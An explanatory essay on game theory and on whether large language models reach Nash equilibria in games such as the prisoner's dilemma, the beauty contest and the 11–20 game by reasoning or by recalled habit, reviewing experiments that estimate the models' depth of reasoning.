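# Whether Language Models Reach Equilibria by Reasoning or by Learned Habit

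## Games, equilibrium and how language models are made to play

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. Its best-known concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Researchers have recently given standard games to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the models have often chosen the equilibrium action. Researchers disagree about why. A model may work out the action from the payoffs and the opponent's likely behavior, which economists call an eductive explanation, or it may repeat a response fixed by training, which they call an evolutive one. Most of the games come from economics, where experimenters had long tested them on students. The evidence is hard to interpret without knowing the rules of these games.

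### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

Each player in a game has a list of possible actions. Once everyone has picked an action, each player receives a payoff, a number that represents how good the result is for that player. A two-player game can be shown as a table called a payoff matrix. One player's actions label the rows, the other's label the columns, and each cell holds two payoffs, the row player's first. In a one-shot game, the players choose once, without seeing each other's choices.

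The most famous example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners sit in separate cells, and each can stay silent, which game theorists call cooperating, or confess and incriminate the other, which they call defecting. With the usual payoffs the matrix looks like this:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy for Row, meaning that it gives a better result than any alternative whatever the other player does. The same holds for Column. If both players follow this argument, they get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

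Many games have no dominant strategy, so a player needs some expectation of what the opponent will do. A best response is the action with the highest payoff given what a player expects the others to do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection. Checking the four cells of the matrix confirms this. From mutual cooperation, either player gains 2 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player gains 1 by defecting. From mutual defection, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

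As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, each prisoner needs to know only their own payoffs to see why they should defect, not what the other wants or whether the other is rational. A player who defects may therefore have chosen the equilibrium move without thinking about the opponent, which limits what the game can reveal about strategic reasoning.

Defection is the equilibrium action in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but repeating the game can change that. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not defect in every round. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented that this did not make defection irrational in a single play. He also described a strategy for repeated play with no fixed end, in which a player cooperates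 until the other defects and then defects forever. Two players who both use this strategy can be in equilibrium while cooperating in every round.

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a rabbit. The stag is worth 2 to each hunter, but only if both hunt it, while a rabbit is worth 1 whatever the other hunter does. The hunters are in equilibrium if both hunt the stag or if both hunt rabbits, so each hunter's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do.

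All the strategies so far have been pure strategies, meaning one definite action. Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; Row wins a point from Column if the coins match and loses a point to Column if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. A mixed strategy gives each action a probability, and if both players show heads half the time, neither can do better by changing strategy. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

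A proposed pair of strategies can be close to equilibrium or far from it, and exploitability measures the distance: it is how much the players could gain in total by best responding to the proposed strategies. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, use it for zero-sum games, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. If A is the matrix of Row's payoffs, p is Row's mixed strategy and q is Column's, the formula comes down to

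$$\text{exploitability} = \max_i (Aq)_i - \min_j (p^{\top}A)_j$$

The first term is the most Row could earn against q, and the second is the least Column could hold Row to when Row plays p. If Row always shows heads in matching pennies and Column mixes evenly between heads and tails, the first term is 0, because Row earns 0 on average against an even mix whatever Row does. But Column could switch to tails and win a point every time, so the second term is −1 and the exploitability is 1. Exploitability is 0 exactly when the two strategies form an equilibrium, as they do here when both players mix evenly.

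### Guessing what other players will guess

The beauty contest requires much more of a player than the prisoner's dilemma does. Its name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will pick. Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995) used a numerical version to study how far people reason about one another. Every player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, most often two-thirds, wins the prize. Players who tie share it.

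The only equilibrium is for everyone to name 0. If the highest number anyone names is positive, two-thirds of the average must lie below it, so the player who named it would have a better chance with a lower number.

A player can approach 0 in steps. Someone with no idea what the others will do might say 50, the middle of the range. If the others average 50, the best guess is about 33.3. If the others have all thought of that and say 33.3, the best guess is 22.2, then 14.8, then 9.9, and so on towards 0. The level-k model turns these steps into types of player. A level-0 player does not reason about others and on average says 50; a level-k player best responds to players of level k minus 1. In the two-thirds game the level-k guess is therefore

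$$50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k$$

which drops below 1 at level 10 but never quite reaches 0. There is another way down, which starts from the top: nobody should name more than 66.7, because the target cannot be higher than that even if everyone says 100, and once everyone knows this nobody should name more than 44.4. Nagel found that people's guesses bunched around the steps from 50, not the steps from 100.

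In the first round of her two-thirds sessions, the average guess was 36.73 and nobody chose 0. The winning guess was about 25, so a player who had worked out the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have lost. Guessing 0 is the best response only when opponents also guess 0 or very close to it. A language model that answers 0 has given the equilibrium action, but if the prompt describes ordinary human opponents, it has probably not given the best response.

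The fraction can also be larger than one. With a target of four-thirds of the average, the steps from 50 go up instead of down, to 66.7, 88.9 and then the ceiling of 100. Kader and Lee (2025) gave both versions to models in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, and they list 100 as the only equilibrium of the four-thirds version. Nagel correctly finds two, everyone at 100 and everyone at 0, provided the group is large enough. With eleven players, if only one moves away from 0, the average hardly changes and that player ends up further from the target than the others. But steps of reasoning that start from 50 lead only to 100.

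In a level-k model, each player assumes that all the others reason exactly one level below them, so a level-2 player assumes that everyone else is level 1. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) relaxes part of this assumption. In its model, a player who takes k steps of reasoning still ignores anyone who takes as many or more, but expects a mixture of all the lower types in their true relative proportions. The number of steps players take follows a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts with a single parameter. That parameter, tau, is the average number of reasoning steps.

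With tau at 1.5, for example, there are three step-1 players for every two at step 0. A step-2 player in the two-thirds game expects 40 percent of the others to average 50 and 60 percent to guess 33.3. The expected average is therefore 40, and the player's best guess is 26.7. A level-2 player would guess 22.2. Camerer and his coauthors found that a tau of about 1.5 fits human play across many games, which gives a useful comparison for the values that later studies report for language models.

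The beauty contest is an imperfect measure of reasoning because 0 is both the end point of a long chain of reasoning and a well-known answer. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game without such an answer. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. The obvious request is 20, the largest sum on offer, and it counts as level 0. The best response to 20 is 19, which is level 1, and the best response to 19 is 18, which is level 2. The chain continues down to 11, but the best response to 11 is 20, so the best responses form a cycle and the game has no pure equilibrium.

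The game has a mixed equilibrium. Asking for 20 earns 20 for certain, while asking for 19 earns 19, plus a bonus of 20 if the other player asks for 20. The two requests are therefore equally good only if the other player asks for 20 with a probability of 5 percent. The same reasoning gives probabilities of 10 percent for 19, 15 percent for 18, 20 percent for 17 and 25 percent for 16, leaving 25 percent for 15. Of the 108 economics students who played the basic version for money, 74 percent asked for 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45 percent in equilibrium.

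A researcher who fits levels to choices may credit a player with two steps of reasoning when the player followed a different rule or guessed. Even a request for 20 may be deliberate, because a cautious player may prefer a sure sum to a gamble on the bonus. Arad and Rubinstein therefore asked the students afterwards to explain their requests in writing. Most of those who had chosen 17 to 19 described the steps, while those who had chosen lower numbers often said that they had guessed. Language models call for at least as much caution. Level k and tau describe a model's answers, and a model could answer 22 in a beauty contest by taking two steps from 50 or because 22 often follows such questions in its training text.

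### How a language model comes to play

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, developers give it text from across the internet and have it predict each next word or part of a word. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right one more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months.

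Developers then train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they use selected examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalize others, based on human judgments or, for tasks such as mathematics and programming, an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Models could therefore reach equilibria by learned habit, since the internet text contains solved games, or by reasoning, since the rewards for correct mathematics encourage the kind of calculation that solves new ones.

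To run an experiment, a researcher writes the rules of a game as a prompt, sends it to the model and records the action in the reply. Kader and Lee sent each one-shot beauty contest prompt 100 times independently and treated the replies like those of 100 people in a laboratory. This comparison is convenient but loose, because the replies all come from one set of weights, while people differ in what they know and how they think.

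The replies differ because the model produces probabilities for the next word and software then picks a word at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely word, and higher values make it pick unlikely words more often. Kader and Lee used 0.5 and saw little change in the depth of reasoning at 0.25 or 0.75. Nie and colleagues used 0.7, took four replies per game and based their main score on the best of the four, which is generous, but they also report results for the first reply alone.

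Experimenters can measure a model's mixed strategy in two ways. Nie and colleagues ask the model to state probabilities for both players, and a program then computes the exploitability. Kader and Lee ask for a single action each time, so any mixing can show only in how often the model chooses each action over many replies. The two methods can give different results, since a model might state the right probabilities and still choose one action too often.

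The prompt also affects how much reasoning the model writes before answering. In direct prompting, the model is asked only for an action, while in chain-of-thought prompting it is asked to write out its reasoning first. Reasoning models are trained to do this without being asked. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) included all three approaches, with OpenAI's o1 as the reasoning model.

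Many experimenters first check that the model understands the rules. Kader and Lee asked each model about the rules, about who would win in given cases, and about the best choice when the other players' actions are known, repeating each question 25 times. The last question is the most informative, because a model that answers it correctly and then plays badly is failing to predict the other players rather than miscalculating. These checks can't give a model a motive to win, and any prize mentioned in its prompt is only text. In experiments with human players, Nagel paid the winner of each round 20 German marks, about 13 dollars at the time, and Arad and Rubinstein also paid their students.

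The training text also covers the games. A Google Scholar search for "prisoner's dilemma" returned 62,000 results in 2025, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, and that count excludes most textbooks, lecture notes and blog posts. Nie and colleagues write that the equilibria of the named games in earlier tests appeared thousands of times in the training data. They did not count, but the claim is plausible for the prisoner's dilemma. Other games get much less coverage. Kader and Lee note that the literature on beauty contests deals mainly with targets below one, where the guesses move down, and that the 11–20 game has been studied less than the beauty contest. A model's training data may therefore contain the solution to one game hundreds of times and hardly anything about another that takes no more reasoning to solve.

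## Two explanations of equilibrium play and what each predicts

In his 1950 doctoral thesis, John Nash gave two explanations of why we should expect players to be in equilibrium. One relies on the players' reasoning and the other on their experience. He repeated neither in his other publications, and the second was little known until economists revived it decades later. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) quotes both at length.

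### Equilibrium by reasoning

Nash's rational interpretation of equilibrium applies to a game that people play once, knowing its rules and payoffs. Suppose a theory makes a single prediction about how rational players will act, and the players know the theory. If a player could gain by departing from the prediction, that player would do so and the prediction would be wrong. The prediction can therefore hold only if it is an equilibrium. This argument requires a unique prediction, but the stag hunt has two equilibria, so a hunter cannot use the argument to choose between them.

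The economist Ken Binmore introduced the word "eductive" in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) for explanations in which players reach equilibrium by reasoning about the game and about each other before they act.

Players who reason well must also know enough about each other to reach an equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, call a player rational if the player's action maximizes their payoff given their beliefs. With two players, each must know the other's payoffs, that the other is rational and what the other expects. Suppose Colin thinks Rowena might take a certain action. He knows her payoffs, her expectations about him and that she is rational, so that action must be a best response to her expectations. The same holds for what Rowena thinks Colin might do. Each player therefore expects only best responses to the other's expectations,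 so the two sets of expectations form an equilibrium. With three or more players, the conditions are stricter. Any differences in the players' beliefs must come only from differences in their information, and everyone must know everyone's expectations, know that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

Knowing what an opponent expects is the hardest of these conditions to meet. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who has seen the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain. A language model playing a stranger once has no such information. They also note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can "blunder into" an equilibrium while knowing very little.

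Players who know only that everyone is rational can rule out some actions, and sometimes only the equilibrium remains. *An Exploration of the Eductive Justifications of the Rational-Expectations Hypothesis* (Guesnerie, 1992) studies farmers who must plant before they know the price. Suppose buyers want 12 − 2p units at price p, and farmers who expect a price of p grow p units in total. The price cannot exceed 6, because at 6 nobody buys. Farmers will therefore grow at most 6 units, so the price cannot fall below 3. Knowing this, they will grow at least 3 units, so the price cannot exceed 4.5, and the next step raises the minimum to 3.75. Repeating these steps narrows the range toward 4, the equilibrium price. But if buyers want 12 − p units and farmers grow 2p, the same reasoning cannot exclude any price from 0 to 12, although the equilibrium price is still 4.

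Players can also predict each other only up to a point. Binmore imagined two computing machines, each of which receives a description of the other, calculates what the other will do and then picks the best response. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, neither machine ever finishes, because each must first work through the other's calculation, which includes its own. Real players have to stop reasoning at some point, as the players in level-k models do.

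### Equilibrium by repetition

Nash's other interpretation, "mass-action," does not require players to have "the ability and inclination to go through any complex reasoning processes." He imagined a large population of players for each position in the game, with one player drawn at random from each population every time the game is played. The players learn from experience what payoff each action tends to bring. If they then use only the actions with the highest payoffs, the proportions in which the populations use the various actions form an equilibrium, even if no individual ever randomizes. Binmore calls explanations like this "evolutive" because they attribute the behavior to learning, imitation or selection rather than to reasoning.

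Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, is a simple example. Each player counts how often the opponent has taken each action, treats those frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy and plays a best response to them. In matching pennies, Row wants the coins to match, so if Column has shown 60 heads and 40 tails, Row shows heads. Once Row has shown more heads than tails, Column shows tails, and once Column has shown more tails than heads, Row switches to tails too. The players keep switching, but each one's overall share of heads approaches one half, the equilibrium share. Neither player needs to know the other's payoffs or consider how the other thinks.

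*Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) describes a trial-and-error rule in which players react only to their own payoffs and occasionally experiment. In a broad class of games that have a pure equilibrium, players who follow this rule and experiment rarely enough play such an equilibrium almost all the time.

Some processes of this kind don't reach equilibrium. Fictitious play converges in zero-sum games but can cycle forever in others. In the seminar on Nash's work, the economist Jörgen Weibull considered players who only imitate actions already in use. If everyone starts with the same bad action, they keep it forever because nobody sees a better one. But if every action is in use at the start and actions with above-average payoffs tend to spread, any state the population settles into is an equilibrium.

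Selection and reasoning can also lead to different results in the same game. If players know how many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma they will play, they can reason backwards from the last round and conclude that they should defect from the start. Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, modeled populations in which successful strategies spread and new ones occasionally appear by mutation. When each player cooperated until a round set by its strategy or until the opponent defected, populations with rare mutation had a stable state in which everyone defected from the start. Lindgren and Verendel then added players who always cooperate in the first two rounds, and others who defect at first but cooperate in response to those opening moves. Defection throughout was still the only equilibrium outcome, but with many payoffs the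 population kept cycling through different mixtures of strategies, even when mutation was very rare.

### Recall, habit and computation

Training a language model resembles several of these processes. Pre-training is close to imitation, because the model learns to continue text as people wrote it. If writers never discuss the right action in some game, the model won't learn it by imitation alone. Reinforcement learning is closer to trial and error. Neither guarantees that the model will learn the best action in a particular game. Binmore argued that selection among ideas that spread from person to person would make people behave rationally. The economist Robert Sugden objected that a person's behavior depends on many such ideas at once, and that ideas that spread well separately may work badly together. A similar objection applies to models, because the weights that produce a model's answer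 to a game must also work for every other task it was trained on.

A trained model could choose an action in three ways. In recall, it recognizes a game from its training text and gives the known answer. In habit, features of the prompt trigger a response learned in training, such as choosing whichever action is called "cooperate", whether or not the model has seen that game before. In computation, the model works out the action from the payoffs and, if the game requires it, from what the opponent is likely to do. Computation differs from the other two in that the action changes when the payoffs change in a way that matters.

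Reasoning can itself be a product of training. A child learns long division at school and still calculates when dividing two new numbers. Likewise, if a model learned in training to eliminate dominated strategies and applies that method to a new matrix, the method's origin is evolutive, but the model makes its choice by reasoning. Selection can also shape reasoning. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025) models a population in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason in a six-step game. When their reasoning was only slightly noisy, players who did not reason coexisted with players who reasoned one step ahead and were biased towards high but uncertain rewards. Selection had favored this biased reasoning, but the players still carried it out each time they played.

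The same calculation can take place in a player's head or over many years. If the farmers in the first example above don't reason and just expect last year's price, the price goes from 6 to 3, 4.5 and 3.75, the same limits that reasoning farmers work out in advance. Brown, too, first imagined fictitious play as something a player would simulate mentally before a game. *A spectrum of equilibration processes in game theory* (Walliser, 1998) therefore places the processes on a scale. It runs from players who simulate one another perfectly, to players who update their beliefs from what others did, to players who adjust to their own past payoffs, and finally to players with fixed strategies that selection spreads or eliminates. Walliser adds that the processes can be mixed. A language model could well mix them, for instance by recalling that a game is a prisoner's dilemma and then checking the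 payoffs.

### Why an equilibrium choice is ambiguous

A model that answers 0 in the beauty contest may have derived the answer, recalled it, or followed a habit of naming a low number whenever a prompt mentions a fraction of an average. If each of these processes would produce 0 nine times in ten, the answer is not evidence for one over the others.

When a model doesn't play the equilibrium, the result is just as hard to interpret. In Nagel's experiment, a guess of about 25 won, and the equilibrium guess of 0 would have lost. A researcher who only counts equilibrium choices would therefore rank a model that correctly predicted ordinary opponents below one that guessed 0. But a guess of 25 doesn't prove that the model reasoned, because it could have learned the winning guess from published accounts of the experiment. The model may also have a different aim from the one the researcher assumes.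 Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma lowers a player's own payoff, but it makes sense if the player wants the highest total payoff, which is 6 if both cooperate and at most 5 otherwise.

### Six tests

Researchers can learn more by changing something on which the explanations disagree.

| Test | If the model computes its choice | If it relies on recall or habit |
|---|---|---|
| Relabeling | It picks the same action under the new name | It follows the name, or no longer recognizes the game |
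| Altered payoffs | It switches to the action that is now right | It keeps the familiar answer |
| Unfamiliar games | It still plays well, with more errors as the games get harder | It uses a crude rule or the answer to a similar game |
| Information about the opponent | It moves to the new best response | It changes little, or reacts to the wording |
| Stated belief and action | Its action is a best response to its stated belief | The two agree only by chance or because it learned them together |
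| Intervention on the reasoning or network | Changing a step changes the action to match | The action stays the same |

Relabeling a game does not change its payoffs, so a model that computes its choice should make the same one under any labels if the game has one clear answer. A model that does so may still have recognized the prisoner's dilemma from the numbers 3, 0, 5 and 1 rather than worked out the answer. Sensitivity to names is not always a failure of reasoning, because in a game with several equilibria, a name can help players guess which one the others will choose.

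Altered payoffs test recall more directly. In the prisoner's dilemma matrix from the previous section, suppose that both players get 2 whenever only one of them cooperates. Cooperating is now dominant, because it earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 2 instead of 1 against a defector. A model that still defects is probably repeating an old answer, or has misread the table. But a model could choose correctly in both games without considering the opponent. If it always picked the row containing its largest payoff, it would defect in the original game and cooperate in the altered one. Researchers therefore need some games in which that rule gives the wrong action.

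It is hard to tell whether a game is unfamiliar to a model. Outside researchers can rarely search the model's training data, and a game with a new story may have a well-known structure. Failure on an unfamiliar game is also ambiguous, because a model that reasons may still lose track of the payoffs in a large matrix. Even a model that solves every new matrix has shown only that it can calculate equilibria, which is a different skill from predicting what a real opponent will do.

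Information about the opponent helps tell the two explanations apart only in games where the best response depends on it, such as the beauty contest but not the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If a beauty contest prompt describes the other players as game theorists, a lower guess may be a sign of reasoning, but those words also tend to appear near the answer 0 in training text. It is safer to state something unusual, such as that a large group of other players will all name 60. A guess near 40 then hits the target and is unlikely to come from memory.

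Asking a model for its beliefs checks whether it is rational in Aumann and Brandenburger's sense. Agreement between its stated belief and its action is weak evidence in small games. With two actions, a model that chose at random would play a best response to its stated belief half the time, and in a game with a dominant strategy, the dominant action is a best response to every belief. Asking before the model acts may also make it reason more than it otherwise would, and so change the behavior under study. Asking afterwards may lead it to produce a belief that fits the action.

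Interventions come closest to testing what causes a choice. A researcher might edit a model's written reasoning so that the expected average is 30 instead of 50, and see whether the guess drops from about 33 to 20. If the guess stays the same, the model may have acted from habit, or it may have calculated the answer inside the network without using the text. If the guess drops, the model may only have followed the edited text, and might not have reasoned that way unprompted. Researchers can avoid relying on the text by changing activity inside the network, but a change that alters the choice may have disrupted something more general, such as how the model reads numbers.

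## Depth of reasoning estimated from beauty contests and guessing games

Economists can infer little about a player from a single guess in a beauty contest, so to estimate how deeply players reason, they collect many guesses and find the mixture of reasoning depths most likely to have produced them. By this method, reasoning models usually get higher estimates than people in the standard contest. But the estimates vary greatly between games, and even a stable estimate would not show how a model arrived at its guesses.

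### How guesses become an estimate

Kader and Lee use maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values that make the observed guesses most probable. For the level-k model they allow six types of player: levels 0 to 4, and a type that names the equilibrium. Level-0 players pick any whole number from 0 to 100 with equal probability. Every other type aims at the guess its level predicts and misses by a small random error. If $f_k$ is the share of type k among the players, and $h_k(y)$ is the probability that a player of that type guesses y, the overall probability of a guess y is

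$$P(y)=\sum_k f_k\,h_k(y)$$

The program then searches for the shares that maximize the product of these probabilities over all replies. Replies bunched at 22 raise the estimated share of level 2. A reply of 80 is far from every predicted guess, so only level 0 can account for it.

The cognitive hierarchy model assumes that the shares of players taking each number of steps follow a Poisson distribution, so a single number, tau, determines all of them. With tau at 1.5, 22 percent of players take no steps, 33 percent take one, 25 percent take two and 13 percent take three. A single number is easy to compare across language models, but a Poisson distribution has only one peak, so it fits badly if a model answers at level 0 half the time and at level 3 the other half. A tau of 0 means that random guessing fits the replies better than any positive number of steps does. This can happen even when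 the replies aren't random, because a model may keep giving a number that no step predicts.

The human benchmark is also uncertain. Kader and Lee estimate a tau of 0.00 from Nagel's data on the two-thirds contest, with a 95 percent interval from 0.00 to 1.09. Yet the guesses of Nagel's players clustered around the first few steps of reasoning, and Camerer and his coauthors found that a tau of about 1.5 was typical of people across many games. The spread of people's guesses may therefore explain part of any gap between models and people.

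### Six models in three games

Kader and Lee tested three standard models and three reasoning models, collecting 100 answers from each in every condition. All except Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking date from before 2025, so most of these results are now history. The instructions asked each model to act as a human decision maker playing against humans. In the baseline contest there were eleven players and a target of two-thirds of the average. These are the estimates of tau:

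| | Target 2/3 | Target 1/2 | Target 4/3 | Target 2/3, two players | Two-person guessing game | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.87 | not tested | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.42 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 7.09 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking (reasoning) | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.00 | 2.33 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
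| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2.46 | 2.12 | 0.00 | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

In the standard contest, o1 and Claude 4 are well ahead, although Claude 4's interval is wide, from 0.00 to 4.23. Every model had passed the comprehension test, so the weaker ones fell short in predicting the other players rather than in arithmetic.

A high tau does not guarantee good play. With tau at 4.42, a player who takes four steps guesses about 16 and would usually have lost to Nagel's students, whose winning guess was about 25.

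GPT-4's estimated depth of reasoning drops from 2.39 to 0.56 when the target changes from two-thirds to one-half of the average, although both contests require the same reasoning and the guesses still move down. A model that gave the same answer in both contests could show a drop like this. A guess of 22 is level 2 in the two-thirds contest but close to level 1 in the one-half contest, where the level-1 guess is 25. The reasoning models' estimates mostly drop too, but stay above 2.

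The two-person guessing game, which Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford published in 2006, is harder to play from memory. Each player has a range of allowed guesses and a personal target, and earns more the closer their guess is to their target times the opponent's guess. Suppose the first player may guess from 100 to 900 with a target of 0.5, and the second from 100 to 500 with a target of 1.5. Level-0 guesses average 500 for the first player and 300 for the second, so the first player's level-1 guess is half of 300, or 150. The second player's level-1 guess would be 750, but the upper limit reduces it to 500, so the first player's level-2 guess is 250. The first player's guesses at higher levels are 112.5, then 187.5, and eventually the equilibrium guess of 100. A habit of naming lower numbers would not reproduce this sequence, because it goes up and down.

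The models played sixteen such games in a row without feedback. Kader and Lee left out GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which got nearly all the questions about best responses wrong. Among the others, o1 had an estimated depth of reasoning of 2.84 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 0.69, compared with 1.78 for people. The intervals for o1 and people overlap, but o1 chose the equilibrium more often than people did in 12 of the 16 games, and Claude 4 did so in 10. These results are the study's best evidence for reasoning. The numbers in all sixteen games come from the 2006 article, so a model could have seen the solutions, but it is much less likely to remember sixteen of them than to remember that the answer to a beauty contest is 0.

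In the 11–20 game, the order reverses. People have an estimated tau of 3.14, and no model exceeds 1.21, although all six understood the rules. Many of o1's and Claude 4's answers were either 20 or apparently random. Gemini 2.0 gave many answers at both high and low levels. It did about as well as people by the level-k estimate, but its tau is only 1.00 because a Poisson distribution cannot fit two separate peaks.

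Kader and Lee also ran a variant in which a player who asks for 20 gets 20, any other request earns 17, and the bonus for undercutting by one stays the same. Once a player asks for less than 20, going lower costs nothing extra, so players should be more willing to do it. The answers of o1, Claude 3.5 and Claude 4 did move lower, which suggests that these models took some account of the payoffs. Gemini 2.0's answers moved back toward level 1, yet its tau rose from 1.00 to 1.89 because the formula fits answers in one cluster better. Comparing models by tau alone would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion.

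### Ten rounds with feedback

In another experiment, eleven copies of the same model played the beauty contest for ten rounds. After each round, Kader and Lee told every copy the average, the target, and whether it had won. When the target was two-thirds of the average, every model except Gemini 1.5 was guessing close to 0 by the tenth round, and the reasoning models got there faster. Gemini 1.5 reached about level 3. Kader and Lee interpret these results as showing that feedback lets models refine their strategic understanding.

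A much simpler process would look similar. Suppose all eleven players start at 50, and in every later round each one names two-thirds of the last average. By the tenth round they are at

$$50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^9 \approx 1.3$$

and none of them has ever considered what the others will do next. This is an evolutive route to equilibrium, much like the farmers who expect last year's price. Only a model that falls faster than this rule must be anticipating the others, or recalling where the game ends.

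### When the target is above the average

When the target is four-thirds, o1's tau falls from 4.42 to 0.95, and the other five models have a tau of 0. This contest should be easier than the usual one, since three steps up from 50 are enough to reach the ceiling of 100. The level-k estimates show some non-random answers, but only from the reasoning models.

Kader and Lee suspect that the models learned the game mainly from texts in which the guesses move down. The comprehension test supports this suspicion to some extent, because all six models could pick a winning number in the upward contest when they knew the other guesses. A player who can multiply 50 by two-thirds four times can surely also multiply it by four-thirds three times. If the suspicion is right, some of the depth these models showed in the standard contest was a habit of moving down.

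But people also do badly in the upward contest. Kader and Lee estimate a tau of 0.36 for the 51 people who played Nagel's version, and Teck-Hua Ho, Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt earlier estimated a tau of 0 with a target of 1.3. Hardly any of these people can have read dozens of papers on downward beauty contests, so a low tau in the upward contest is not evidence of a habit learned from training text.

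The human data make o1's low estimate in the upward contest unsurprising, but they do not explain why its tau fell by more than three steps, from an interval of 4.00 to 4.77 in the standard contest to one of 0.74 to 0.96 in the upward one. By the same method, people's tau in the standard contest is 0.00, so it could not fall, and the two human intervals overlap too much to show whether the direction made any difference to people. For Claude 4, it is uncertain whether tau fell at all, since its interval in the standard contest already reached down to 0.

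People's raw guesses were higher than those of five of the six models, including o1, even though o1 has a higher tau than people do. The exception was Claude 4, whose tau is 0. A player gets a high tau by landing on the predicted steps, so guesses that are high but irregular do little to raise it.

The prompts may also have affected the estimates. Each one included two worked examples, because the models did better on the comprehension questions with them. In the standard contest, the reader wins one example with 14, close to the 16 that four steps give at o1's tau. In the upward contest, the winning guess in the same example is 30, which is far from the guess at any step, and in the other example it is 70, close to the level-1 guess of 66.7. A model that relied on the examples could therefore have looked like a deep reasoner in the first contest and a shallow or random one in the second.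 Running both contests again without examples would show how much they mattered.

Whatever caused the low guesses, the models corrected them quickly. In the ten-round version of the upward contest, they all began at level 0, but every model except Gemini 1.5 reached 100, apparently faster than people did.

### Lower guesses than people, and a missed shortcut

Two early chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both answered 50 when Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) asked them on February 7, 2024, to play a three-player contest with a target of two-thirds (*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*). Claude 2 worked out that the target could not exceed about 67 and settled on the middle of the range. ChatGPT said it was following a common strategy called the "centipede game", which is a different game. One reply from each model is weak evidence, but ChatGPT's looks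 like game theory recalled in the wrong context.

A year later, models were guessing well below people. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) recreated sixteen scenarios from published experiments and collected 50 answers per scenario from each of five models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. In the two-thirds contest, where Nagel's players averaged 36.73, the models' averages ranged from 2.80 to 22.24 (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*). When the target was half the average, people averaged about 27, Claude 12.72 and Llama 2.00.

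The models whose averages suggest deeper reasoning, Llama most of all, were worse at predicting people's guesses. Against people averaging 36.73, the best guess was two-thirds of that, or 24.5, so the model average of 22.24 was nearly right and the one of 2.80 was far off. In the one-half contest, the best guess against people would have been about 13.5, which is close to Claude's average. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* attributes the models' losses to overestimating how rational people are, whether students or experienced scientists.

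Some of the other scenarios do suggest that the models responded to the rules. In one, the target is half of the highest number instead of half of the average. If people guess roughly at random, the highest number is close to 100 and the target close to 50, so a sensible player should guess higher than before. Claude and GPT-4o both did. A model that gave a low number whenever a prompt mentioned a fraction would not have raised its guess.

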